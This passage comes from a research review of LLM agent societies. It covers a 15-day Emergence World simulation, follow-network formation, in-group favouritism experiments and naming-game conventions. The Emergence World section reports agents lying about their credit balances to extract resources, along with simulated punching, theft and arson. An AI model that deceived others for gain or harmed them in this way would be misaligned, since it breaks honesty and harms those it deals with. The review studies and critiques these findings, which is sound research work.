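At first, villagers paid about 20% in tax whichever side the campaigners were on. Halfway through, a vote changed the law in the direction the campaigners wanted, and payments changed in the same direction. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the average fell from 20% to 9%. In runs where the researchers collected opinions but left the law unchanged, payments stayed the same. Three agents could therefore change what 25 others paid by getting the law changed, but hearing complaints about the tax did not lead villagers to evade it.

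### Five towns with the same ten characters

Akkil and colleagues ran a much longer comparison on Emergence World, the platform that gives each agent three memory stores. They ran five towns for 15 days, each with the same ten characters, including Kade, a risk researcher, Flora, a resource strategist, and Anchor, a conflict mediator. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth was mixed, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

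Agents in these towns die permanently if their energy reaches zero. Energy falls constantly, and recharging it costs credits. Each agent begins with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on grants. Agents can also propose laws at the town hall. A proposal that wins 70% support takes effect, even if it removes an agent from the town.

The rules prohibit violence, theft and arson, but the harness provides a tool for each. Akkil and colleagues say this is meant to create "genuine moral dilemmas". The wording is not neutral, because the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, which agents need, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent could read as an invitation to play such a character.

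The table combines figures from the paper and from an online account by Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

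The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected their own survival, and all died within a week. A low crime count can mean that agents are orderly or that they are doing very little.

Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, despite an instruction in their prompt not to vote for everything. Approval was between 55% and 85% in the Gemini town and around 55% in the mixed town, while the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude result as rubber-stamping, but the voting procedure may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal needed the support of seven of the ten agents, including its author, so it passed automatically once six others had voted for it. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so several agents probably never voted on a typical one, and the count would miss any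 objections they had.

Agents could also declare a relationship with any other agent, choosing from 20 types such as collaborator, rival or best friend. Ten agents can make 90 declarations if each names every other agent once. The Gemini town had 43, the mixed town about 34, the Claude town about 32 and the GPT-5-mini town one. Claude agents used five of the 20 types, compared with twelve in the mixed town. The counts include rivalries, so the Gemini town's higher number doesn't mean its agents were friendlier.

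The deception figures make it less clear that Claude was the best-behaved model. The researchers confirmed 18 deceptions about resources in the Claude town. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. To find these cases, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag suspect actions in the logs, then checked each one against the records. They set aside 11 more cases in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments the agents had declared beforehand.

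A lie sent to five agents counts as five deceptions, and all 29 of these cases came from about six episodes. The Claude agents also had far more time to lie than the Grok agents. Ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, which is 150 agent-days, and there was one confirmed deception for every eight agent-days. The Grok town had four deceptions in at most about 40 agent-days, or at least one for every ten. Per agent-day, the two towns were therefore about equally deceptive, even though one had no crimes and the other had 183.

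### One role, two kinds of conduct

The logs suggest that role descriptions influenced agents' conduct in both the peaceful and the violent towns. Flora's role is to promote taxes, penalties and redistribution, and to make doing nothing expensive. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" that would take credits from stagnant agents, which passed. On the first day in the Grok town, Flora threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and then stole Anchor's credits.

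Anchor's role description calls complacency the enemy and recommends public challenges, including physical confrontations. In the Claude town, Anchor proposed a law that public research claims must be testable. In the Grok town, another agent, Blackbox, punched Anchor, who punched back with the words "punch the complacency out!"

In these cases, the agents took their aims and much of their vocabulary from their roles, but their methods varied with the town. Akkil and colleagues chose the extracts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happened. In a milder example from the mixed town, Lovely, an agent running on Claude whose role was to preserve the community's shared history, used 47 bricks to build a monument to agents who had died.

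In the Grok town, the first punches came within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. This casts doubt on the researchers' explanation, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the crimes occurred because the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Long runs may still matter for other behaviour.

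### What each comparison changes

Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates, the percentage of an agent's actions that break the rules, vary with the model rather than the role. Their main example is Kade, the risk researcher, whose rate was 0.07% on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% on Grok in the Grok town. Kade's role was the same in both towns, but both the model and the neighbours differed. In the Grok town, Kade lived with nine other Grok agents, and agents there regularly answered threats with thefts and punches. A Claude agent might have retaliated more often there, and a Grok agent might have had little reason to fight among Claude agents.

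Comparisons between single-model towns can't separate the effect of an agent's model from the effect of its company, because replacing the model replaces both the agent and its nine neighbours. The table shows what changes in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Role | Model | Company | Violation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kade on Claude in the mixed town, Kade on Grok in the Grok town | Same | Different | Different | 0.07%, 3.6% |
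| Kade on Claude in the Claude town and in the mixed town | Same | Same | Different | 0%, 0.07% |
| Grok agents in the Grok town and in the mixed town | Different mix | Same | Different | 4.6%, 0.4% |
| Gemini agents and Claude agents in the mixed town | Different | Different | Nearly the same | 4.2%, 0.04% |
| Flora and Anchor, both on Gemini in the mixed town | Different | Same | Nearly the same | 7.8%, 0.6% |

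None of these comparisons changes only the model. The mixed town comes closest, since all its agents had nearly the same neighbours. The Gemini agents there broke the rules about a hundred times as often as the Claude agents. But only one agent held each role, so the gap could partly reflect differences between roles, such as resource strategist and risk researcher.

Agents running on the same model also differed widely. Of the three Gemini agents, Flora had a violation rate of 7.8%, Mira 3.1% and Anchor 0.6%. Anchor had the lowest rate despite having the role that recommends physical confrontation, so a role's text does not reliably predict an agent's conduct. Anchor's rate was also lower than those of Blackbox on Grok (1.4%) and Horizon on GPT-5-mini (2.0%). Flora and Mira together committed 216 of the 237 violations in the per-agent count, so the Gemini average mostly reflects those two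 agents.

The model is still the best candidate for the strongest influence on whether agents broke explicit rules. Rule-breaking rates differed a hundredfold between models in the mixed town, compared with thirteenfold between roles on Gemini and roughly tenfold between towns for the Grok agents. Role seems to have more influence on what agents try to achieve. This ranking is tentative, because a role's effect can't be separated from the personal history of the one agent that held it.

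Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The online account gives a total of 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the per-agent count gives 237. The paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Discrepancies this large matter little for a hundredfold gap, but they make small differences between towns hard to trust.

### Did the agents pick up each other's norms?

Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for a change in how closely an agent follows rules, caused by the conduct of the agents around it. They report that in the mixed town, Claude agents began to break rules they had followed when they lived only with other Claude agents, while Grok agents broke far fewer than they had in the all-Grok town.

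The evidence about Claude rests on three acts by Kade, one of the two Claude agents. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole Flora's credits twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. The threat should not be in the tally, which is supposed to include only punches, thefts and arson.

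In the Claude town, Kade had no violations in 1,826 actions. At the rate from the mixed town, the expected number was 1.3. If every action carried the same small risk, the chance of having none would be about one in four. The other nine agents in the Claude town also had clean records, so chance probably doesn't fully explain Kade's. But no one in that town was burning down houses, so Kade's company may also have made a difference.

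Direct reciprocity is enough to explain Kade's behaviour. All three acts targeted the agent who had burned Kade's home, and Kade did not go on to rob anyone else. Akkil and colleagues suggest in their online account that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's behaviour doesn't show this. It counts as normative drift under the broad definition, because another agent's conduct led Kade to break a rule, but it is no evidence that Kade had come to regard theft as acceptable.

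The change in the Grok agents is much larger. The three in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok town's rate, they would have committed about 105. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but roles might explain part of it, because the Grok town's rate is an average over all ten characters and only three of them ran on Grok in the mixed town. Flora and Anchor, who were heavily involved in the early fighting in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one.

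The remaining difference probably does come from company, though not necessarily from norms. In the Grok town, an agent that punched another was likely to be punched back and then retaliate. With less combative neighbours, these exchanges would end sooner and everyone would commit fewer violations, even if no agent adopted a new standard. Akkil and colleagues instead credit a restraining "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but elsewhere they praise the Claude agents there for keeping up their research among a "high-violation majority". The per-agent counts support the first description, since eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them.

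Deaths make the mixed town's results even harder to interpret. Its crime count rose steeply and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to saturation or some kind of internal restraint. The online account gives a simpler explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents had died. One of them was Mira, the second most frequent offender, who cast the deciding vote for her own removal. Agents that survived longer also had more actions on record. The two Claude agents logged 8,168 actions, compared with 2,277 for the three Grok agents, so the two models' rates cover different periods.

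The numbers for each town come from a single run that Akkil and colleagues chose as representative. Across several runs of each set-up, the general outcome stayed the same but the figures varied, so the contrast between an orderly Claude town and a collapsing Grok town is more reliable than any particular percentage. They chose the models partly for their low cost, and more expensive versions may behave differently. Each agent's prompt also included the name of the model it was running on, which could have encouraged agents to act out descriptions of that model from their training data. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

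### Separating role, model and company

A crossed design, which tests every combination of role, model and company, would solve much of this. The smallest useful version has two of each, which makes eight combinations. In each run, researchers would place one test agent in a town with nine others. They would vary the test agent's role and model while keeping its neighbours the same, then repeat all four combinations with the second kind of neighbours.

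Here is an invented example with the role held constant. The percentages are the test agent's violation rates.

| Test agent's model | Among Claude agents | Among Grok agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 0.5% |
| Grok | 0.5% | 4% |

The full table shows that changing only the model adds 0.5 points among Claude agents, and so does changing only the company of a Claude agent. The other three points appear only when a Grok agent lives among Grok agents, which statisticians call an interaction. A comparison of single-model towns would show only the 0% and the 4%, and readers might wrongly attribute the whole gap to the model. If the real numbers looked like this, it would make no sense to ask whether model or company mattered more, because most of the violence would depend on the combination.

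Each combination would need many runs, and the analysis would have to treat each town, not each agent or action, as one observation, because agents in the same town affect each other. Ten runs of each of eight combinations would take 80 towns. That is expensive with 15-day simulations but realistic with simpler ones, such as the survival game Agora-12, for which *Commons*, a page of open research data, lists 60 experiments involving 720 agents and four models. The researchers would also need to keep the model's name out of the prompt and stop deaths from changing the company, perhaps by replacing agents that die or by comparing towns only up to the first death.

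To also test for normative drift, the experiment would then move the test agent from a violent town to a peaceful one after ten days, with its memory intact in half of the runs and erased in the rest. An agent that had only been retaliating should stop once nobody provoked it. If it kept stealing from peaceful neighbours, but only in the runs where it kept its memory, that would be good evidence that it had adopted a new norm in the violent town.

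Emergence AI, the company behind the platform, plans a second season with newer models, according to SourcePulse's *Emergence-World by EmergenceAI*. Testing newer models would show whether the differences between the five towns were specific to the versions tested in spring 2026. To separate the effects of role and model, the organisers would also have to rotate the roles among models, for instance by running Flora on Claude in some mixed towns and on Gemini in others.

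## How do ties and group loyalties form between agents?

A tie is a lasting difference between how an agent treats one particular agent and how it treats the rest. Researchers can count how often an agent picks the same partner when others are available, or how often it returns help. They can also read the labels agents give each other, such as the friendships and rivalries declared in Emergence World. The most informative method is to compare how an agent treats an old acquaintance and a stranger in the same situation, because researchers can then delete the shared history and see whether the difference disappears. Labels and partner counts are weaker evidence, since an agent can declare a friendship without acting on it and may keep choosing a partner only because the harness keeps placing the two together.

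Affectionate language is weak evidence of a tie, since models trained to be helpful are warm to almost everyone. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated a society in which agents could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip about each other. Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B paid a compliment in about 85% of their turns. This rate barely changed when Lee made group labels visible, but agents then complimented members of their own group 12 percentage points more often than they complimented outsiders.

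### Whom an agent picks

Three patterns explain much of the shape of human social networks. People tend to form ties with others who are similar to them (homophily), with those who already have many ties (preferential attachment), and with friends of friends (triadic closure).

Suppose Ines follows Jonas, Jonas follows Kofi, and both Kofi and Marek follow Lena. Ines and Marek write about chess, and the other three write about football. If Ines wants to follow someone new, homophily favours Marek. Preferential attachment favours Lena, who has the most followers, and triadic closure favours Kofi, because Jonas follows him. If Ines picks Marek, Lena becomes a friend of a friend as well as the most popular agent. If Ines then follows Lena, either triadic closure or preferential attachment could be the reason. Such cases are common in real networks, so researchers have to estimate all three tendencies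 together.

Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, did this with records of real networks, including college friendships on Facebook, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts within a company. They removed one contact from each sampled member, then had a model choose a new one from a list that included the missing contact. They modelled the chance of picking candidate *j* for member *i* as proportional to

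d_j^θ_PA · w_ij^θ_H · c_ij^θ_TC

where *d* is the candidate's number of ties, *w* the number of attributes the two share, and *c* their number of common contacts, all rescaled. The exponents measure preferential attachment, homophily and triadic closure. An early version of the study by Papachristou and Yuan gives these values for GPT-4o Mini:

| Network | Homophily | Preferential attachment | Triadic closure |
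|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships at Caltech | 2.13 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | 3.47 | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| Contacts within a company | −0.85 | 1.38 | 0.87 |

At Caltech, doubling a candidate's similarity score made the model about 4.4 times as likely to pick that candidate (2^2.13), while doubling the score for existing ties made it only 1.3 times as likely. In the company, the model was less likely to pick similar candidates (negative homophily) because it tended to connect subordinates with managers.

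In another test, 50 agents each had a random hobby, home location and favourite colour, and could form up to five ties. Sharing a favourite colour affected who formed ties about as much as sharing a hobby did. Sharing a lucky number had much less effect, but lucky numbers had ten possible values instead of three, so each agent had fewer matches to choose from.

These experiments show how a model chooses friends from a list of profiles. The agents were prompted to "select a set of people to be friends with" and never talked to each other. When Papachristou and Yuan required the chosen agent's consent, that agent always agreed. This homophily is not emergent, because a single agent already prefers others like itself. The hubs and clusters are better candidates for emergence, because they build up as agents respond to ties that others have already formed.

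### A year on Chirper

Agents on Chirper could choose whom to follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts and interactions that 32,000 of these agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. Each agent remembered its past actions, and most began with a backstory describing their personality. The harness repeatedly prompted them to choose an action, such as posting, searching, liking or following.

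Hashemi and Macy averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts and compared the averages. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own network community as to random outsiders. Because agents might have grown alike after connecting, the researchers also measured similarity at the time one agent followed another. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents who were already similar to them.

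The similarity therefore came before the tie, but may not have caused it. Agents found posts through keyword searches and trending topics. An agent with a backstory about cats would mostly come across others writing about cats, so it could end up following similar agents even if it chose at random among those it saw.

The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold over a year. It rose among agents without a backstory too, so backstories can't be the whole explanation. A drift across the entire platform could still explain the rise. Detection software recognised the posts as machine-written more easily over time, which suggests that agents' styles were converging generally. Hashemi and Macy call their work "descriptive rather than causal". To isolate influence, researchers would need to compare connected pairs with pairs that started out equally similar but never connected.

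On Chirper, 42.8% of follows were mutual, a share similar to that in human networks, whereas reciprocity on Moltbook is low. Following takes little effort, so even a mutual follow does not show that two agents would make sacrifices to help each other.

### Ties that earn points

In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) rewarded agents for being sociable. Thirty agents running on GPT-4o mini discussed climate change for 15 rounds. Each agent took three actions per round, choosing from public posts, comments, private messages and doing nothing, and could like or dislike what others had posted.

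Each agent's total reward was a weighted average of five rewards, for social interaction, seeking information, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. The reward for emotional support, for example, was the average of (*s* + 1)/2 over the messages and comments an agent received, where *s* is each one's score, from −1 for hostile to 1 for supportive. An agent that received no messages or comments got zero for emotional support.

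The strength of the tie from one agent to another, A, started at zero. If the first agent contacted the second or voted on its posts during a round, the harness applied this rule:

new A = A + min{Δ, (1 − A) · max(0, e − ξ)}

Here *e* is an evidence score between 0 and 1 for how positive or useful the contact was, ξ is the minimum score needed to strengthen the tie, and Δ is the most the tie can grow in one round. In rounds without contact, the harness multiplied A by 1 − δ. In a hypothetical case where A is 0.4, e is 0.7, and ξ and Δ are both 0.2, the tie would grow by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but Δ limits the growth to 0.2, so A becomes 0.6. If δ is 0.1, two rounds without contact reduce A to about 0.49.

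Under this rule, a hostile message counts as contact. If the message's evidence score is below the minimum, the tie stays the same, whereas exchanging no messages would weaken it. Two agents that insult each other every round could therefore keep whatever tie they had, so A is a better measure of contact than of friendship.

Schneider and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the evidence, a formula and a prompt asking the agent to rate each exchange. The agents' ratings produced networks whose density and clustering were often close to those of real networks, though they divided less clearly into communities. In some runs, a "coach" (another prompt to the model) also gave agents tips on what to do next. Coached agents formed more ties, but their rewards improved only modestly. The coach's instructions were to encourage agents to vary their partners, which would tend to work against lasting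 pairs.

Much of the friendliness in these runs was prompted rather than emergent. The planning prompt told agents to use a supportive tone to attract supportive replies and, if social interaction carried a large weight, to reply to anyone who had messaged them in the previous round. But no instruction specified which agents should become close. The pattern of close ties could be emergent if it depended on what the agents wrote to each other and changed from run to run.

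A reward does not rule out a real tie, since human friendships bring benefits too. The rewards in this study stayed in place until the end. Removing them after round 15 could have tested whether agents still preferred their old partners to equally friendly strangers.

### Loyalty to an arbitrary label

Group loyalty can extend to members an agent has never met. In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed how little it takes to produce such loyalty in people. They told schoolboys that they had been put into two groups based on which of two painters they preferred, but in fact assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between anonymous members of the two groups, but could keep none for himself. The boys favoured their own group, even though its members had no shared history. Psychologists have since repeated this "minimal-group" experiment across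 cultures and ages.

Models show a similar tendency in text. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and found that the completions were warm towards the in-group and hostile towards the out-group. Further training on partisan text made models about five times as hostile to out-groups, according to *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* (Tech Policy Press). Group identity may also affect whom models believe. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) examines conformity that depends on identity, and *Truth or Tribe* (2026) warns that agents with similar personas may favour one another's views and so amplify falsehoods.

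Lee tested whether group labels would affect conduct over time. Half of the 20 agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, and they ran on one of six small open models. In each of 500 turns, one agent chose an action towards a random peer, and the harness updated their trust scores, from 0 to 1. Agents trusted both groups equally when they could not see the labels. When they could, average trust was 0.014 to 0.100 higher within groups than between them, depending on the model. Limiting how often agents could cooperate did not increase this bias.

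Lee attributes the trust gap to small differences in treatment that add up over many interactions. But 20 agents form 380 ordered pairs, so an agent acted on any given peer only about 1.3 times per run on average. Agents probably favoured peers mostly because of the label rather than their individual histories.

Two other minimal-group studies from 2026 used allocation tasks closer to Tajfel's. In *Toward a social psychology of AI*, Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had them make a single allocation, while *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tracked such allocations over time. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) points out that every published minimal-group study of language models had let agents favour their own group without giving anything up.

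### When favouritism has a price

Chen put eight copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group. Chen then tested the agents with single decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether they could see their history or the labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the in-group candidate minus those given to the out-group candidate. Agents had to give away all ten points in the free version of the task but could keep some in the costly version. The experiments covered about 4,400 societies, with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

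Among the twelve OpenAI models that showed a clear effect, a label without any history produced a median of about six points of favouritism when giving was free and about two when it was costly. History had a larger effect when giving was costly, adding between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. For gpt-4.1-mini, it added 0.4 points when giving was free and 3.8 when it was costly, and for gpt-5.6-terra the figures were 0.4 and 7.8. History also increased favouritism towards strangers with the same label, by 3.5 points for gpt-4.1-mini.

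The free version's wording may have encouraged agents to take sides. Removing only the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of ten–nil splits from over half to a quarter. That sentence looks like a demand characteristic, a cue to what the experimenter expects.

Some of the change between versions also reflects how much agents gave away. An agent that keeps six of its ten points can show at most four points of favouritism. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model, while those with a history mostly kept fewer than three. In one version of the prompt, agents kept about four points and favoured their group by 2.6 points, or 43% of what they gave. The drop from the free task is smaller as a share of points given than in raw points.

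Chen's scripted histories avoid most of this problem because they can reverse the direction of favouritism. Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones, hid the labels during the final decision, and let agents keep points. Five of the models in the table show favouritism.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was mean and this outsider generous |
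|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group if their own group had done so. In the last column, the eleven stronger models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their own group. Claude Opus 5.5 readily copied generosity towards outsiders but barely copied favouritism towards its own group.

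The history effect depends on the prompt's wording in weaker models. For gpt-4.1-mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect from 3.8 points to about zero. Chen limits the strong claim about history to nine models.

### Betrayal, scandal and offers to leave

Chen also added scripted events after the ten real rounds. In one event, two members of an agent's own group persecuted it for five rounds while the others went along. Agents on every model then said they identified less with their group, and on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models they also gave much less to members who had not taken part. The best remedy was a public reprimand from the rest of the group. Fifteen rounds after the persecution ended, favouritism on gpt-5.6-terra was 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 if the culprits had returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. Stronger models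 still gave the culprits almost nothing.

One member's behaviour affected how agents treated that member more than how they treated the rest of the group. When one member cheated, agents stopped giving points to the cheater but treated the others much as before. Chen expected that when a winner shared a prize, agents would treat the whole group better, but they treated only the winner better.

Agents rarely accepted a free move to a richer group. None did on eight of the fifteen models, and at most 10% did on six others. When the richest group invited them, however, 93% of agents on gpt-4o and all of those on gpt-4o-mini accepted.

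Agents' statements about their loyalty sometimes did not predict what they did. When another group persecuted theirs and a neutral third group was available, no agent running on gpt-4.1 said it would leave. But when offered the chance to leave in exchange for three of their ten points, all of them took it.

### Four explanations for favouritism

Agents might favour their group because its members write like them, because they learned from human text to take sides, because they expect or return favours, or because they copy what the group appears to do. Some experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

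| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in text | Put arbitrary labels on agents running on the same model | Favouritism follows the labels, although neither group has a distinctive style |
| Learned human scripts | Show a label to agents with no history | About six points of favouritism when giving is free, two when it is costly |
| Returned favours | Make one insider mean to the agent and one outsider generous | Stronger models favour the outsider, the smallest favour the insider |
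| Copying the group | Script a history in which the agent's group favours the other side | Favouritism reverses on all fifteen OpenAI models |

Similarity in text may still contribute to the homophily on Chirper, where agents wrote about different things. Not every kind of group bias requires human scripts, since *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* found such bias in agents that had learned from images and rewards, without human text. These agents came to favour groups of a certain colour through familiarity and reward.

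Chen concludes that agents show favouritism by conforming to the behaviour they observe, that group labels extend this favouritism to strangers, and that an individual's record can override it. The evidence for copying is good but does not fully separate it from returning favours. In the ten real rounds, an agent's log contained only allocations it had made or received, so it learned how its group behaved largely from how members had treated it. If they had favoured their own side, they had also been generous to the agent, and giving more back to them would be direct reciprocity.

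Two of Chen's results are harder to explain that way. Agents favoured strangers who had never given them anything, although they might have expected such strangers to be generous too. Agents that only watched a fellow member being persecuted also identified less with their group afterwards, with a drop about half as large as the victims'. The second result is based on what agents said rather than how they divided points.

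Agents also need some initial favouritism to copy. In most of the experiments, giving was free during the ten real rounds, so the labels alone probably produced strong favouritism at the start, which agents then saw and repeated. The model gpt-6-astra almost always started with an even split, so its societies stayed even. But when it saw a scripted history in which other agents favoured their own groups, it favoured its own group by 5.0 points, compared with 0.2 when it saw only its own past choices.

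A clearer test of copying would be to show an agent a log of dealings between other agents in which members of each group favoured the other group. If the agent then gave more to outsiders, it could not be returning a favour, because none of the dealings involved it.

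## How does a convention arise that nobody ordered?

Agents that copy their group can pick up its favouritism. Copying can also settle questions that have no right answer, such as what to call a new object. Everyone gains if they all use the same name, whichever it is. Researchers use the naming game, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels, to study how groups reach such agreements.

### Six rounds with four agents

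With language-model agents, a round of the game has four steps.

1. The harness picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of permitted names and a record of its own recent rounds, and picks a name without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The harness adds the round to both records and drops the oldest round once a record is full.

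Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, and agents can't see rounds in which they did not play.

Suppose Rosa, Emil, Nadia and Tariq each choose between two names, Q and M. In the first round, they choose at random. After that, each picks the name that most of their partners used in their last three rounds or, if there is a tie, the name their latest partner used. This rule is a simplification, but *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that a similar one predicted the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents well. Those agents relied more on their partners' recent choices than on which name had earned them the most points.

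| Round | Pair | Names | Points each | Next choice of Rosa, Emil, Nadia, Tariq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa, Emil | M, M | +100 | M, M, –, – |
| 2 | Nadia, Tariq | Q, Q | +100 | M, M, Q, Q |
| 3 | Rosa, Nadia | M, Q | −50 | Q, M, M, Q |
| 4 | Emil, Nadia | M, M | +100 | Q, M, M, Q |
| 5 | Rosa, Emil | Q, M | −50 | M, M, M, Q |
| 6 | Nadia, Tariq | M, Q | −50 | M, M, M, M |

After two rounds the group is evenly split between M and Q. In round 3, Rosa and Nadia each adopt the other's name, so the split stays even. Then Emil and Nadia happen to meet while both favour M. Their match changes nobody's next choice, but it gives each of them a second M on record. When Emil meets Rosa in round 5, she switches and he doesn't, because one Q can't outweigh two Ms. Tariq switches in round 6 for the same reason. If Rosa had met Tariq in round 4 instead, the same steps with the names reversed could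 have made Q the convention.

The lead grows only because the agents remember more than one round. If they remembered only one, two agents that failed to match would swap names, and the split between names would never change.

### Groups of 24 to 200

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. In their standard setup, 24 agents running the same model chose from ten letters, and each agent had a memory of five rounds. The harness shuffled the list of letters for each agent every time, so that agents could not agree just by picking the first one.

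The models chose a letter for Player 1 in what the prompt described as a "partnership game" with Player 2. The prompt never mentioned a group. The models did not always act as partners, and sometimes accepted a loss to lower the other player's score.

Conventions formed in groups on every model. At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter quickly became dominant. Groups on three of the models had a convention by "population round" 15, while those on Llama-2 took longer. In the team's later work, a population round contains as many pairings as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, each agent had about 30 turns in 15 rounds. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds.

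Groups also agreed when they could choose from all 26 letters, but always on A. Single agents with no history overwhelmingly preferred A, so this agreement shows little about interaction. The ten-letter lists left A out.

Ashery and colleagues compared their groups with a minimal mathematical model in which agents have no language ability. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. A speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The model's average success rate over 10,000 simulations followed a similar curve to that of the language-model groups, so reaching agreement takes very little intelligence.

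When agents in the minimal model can invent words freely, the number of pairings they need grows in proportion to N^(3/2) for N agents. A group four times as large needs eight times as many pairings, or twice as many per agent. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tested how well this process tolerates mistakes by having a language model decide whether the listener accepts a word. They call the chance of accepting a word already on the list π, and the chance of accepting an unfamiliar one φ. For a contest between two words, they derive this condition for agreement:

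3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

The minimal model has π = 1 and φ = 0, which satisfies the condition easily. A listener that never accepts unfamiliar words only has to accept familiar ones a little more than a third of the time. Groups of 150 agents on three small open models nearly always agreed on a word. The exception was Phi-3 at its least random setting, where agents accumulated more than 30 words each and had not settled on one after 175,000 pairings.

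### A preference that appears only after failure

Ashery and colleagues found that groups settled on some letters much more often than others, which should not happen if the letters are interchangeable. To find out why, they cut the list to Q and M. Agents with no history showed no statistically detectable preference on any of the four models, yet groups settled on M more often than Q. The researchers call this collective bias, and refer to M as the "strong" convention and Q as the "weak" one.

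The bias comes from how agents respond to their first few rounds. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-70B, agents repeated the name 99.4% of the time after a match in the first round and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Neither tendency clearly favoured M, but a bias towards it appeared in the third round.

| The agent's first two rounds | Says M after its latest partner said M | Says Q after its latest partner said Q |
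|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the two letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. If all eight histories are equally common, agents say M 56.3% of the time in the third round. Almost four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from agents that had failed to match twice. A match gives an agent a clear reason to repeat a letter, but two mismatches leave it with conflicting evidence, and a slight bias in the model can then determine its choice. Once M is more common, agents that say it match more often, which makes it even more common.

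The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant did not create this effect. When the untuned version of Llama-3.1-70B played with two random strings, it initially chose them about equally often but favoured one by the second round.

Collective bias is emergent in that agents without a history don't show it. But its source is present in every copy of the model, and a researcher can find it by giving a single copy invented records of failed rounds. When agents interact, they produce such records themselves, and the interaction amplifies the bias.

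### Larger groups leave less to chance

The same team, with a fourth member, studied much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). With two names and five remembered rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the team tabulated a model's probability of choosing each name for every record. They then simulated agents that drew their choices from this table, which takes far less computation than running the model each time. The results closely matched those from groups that did run on the model.

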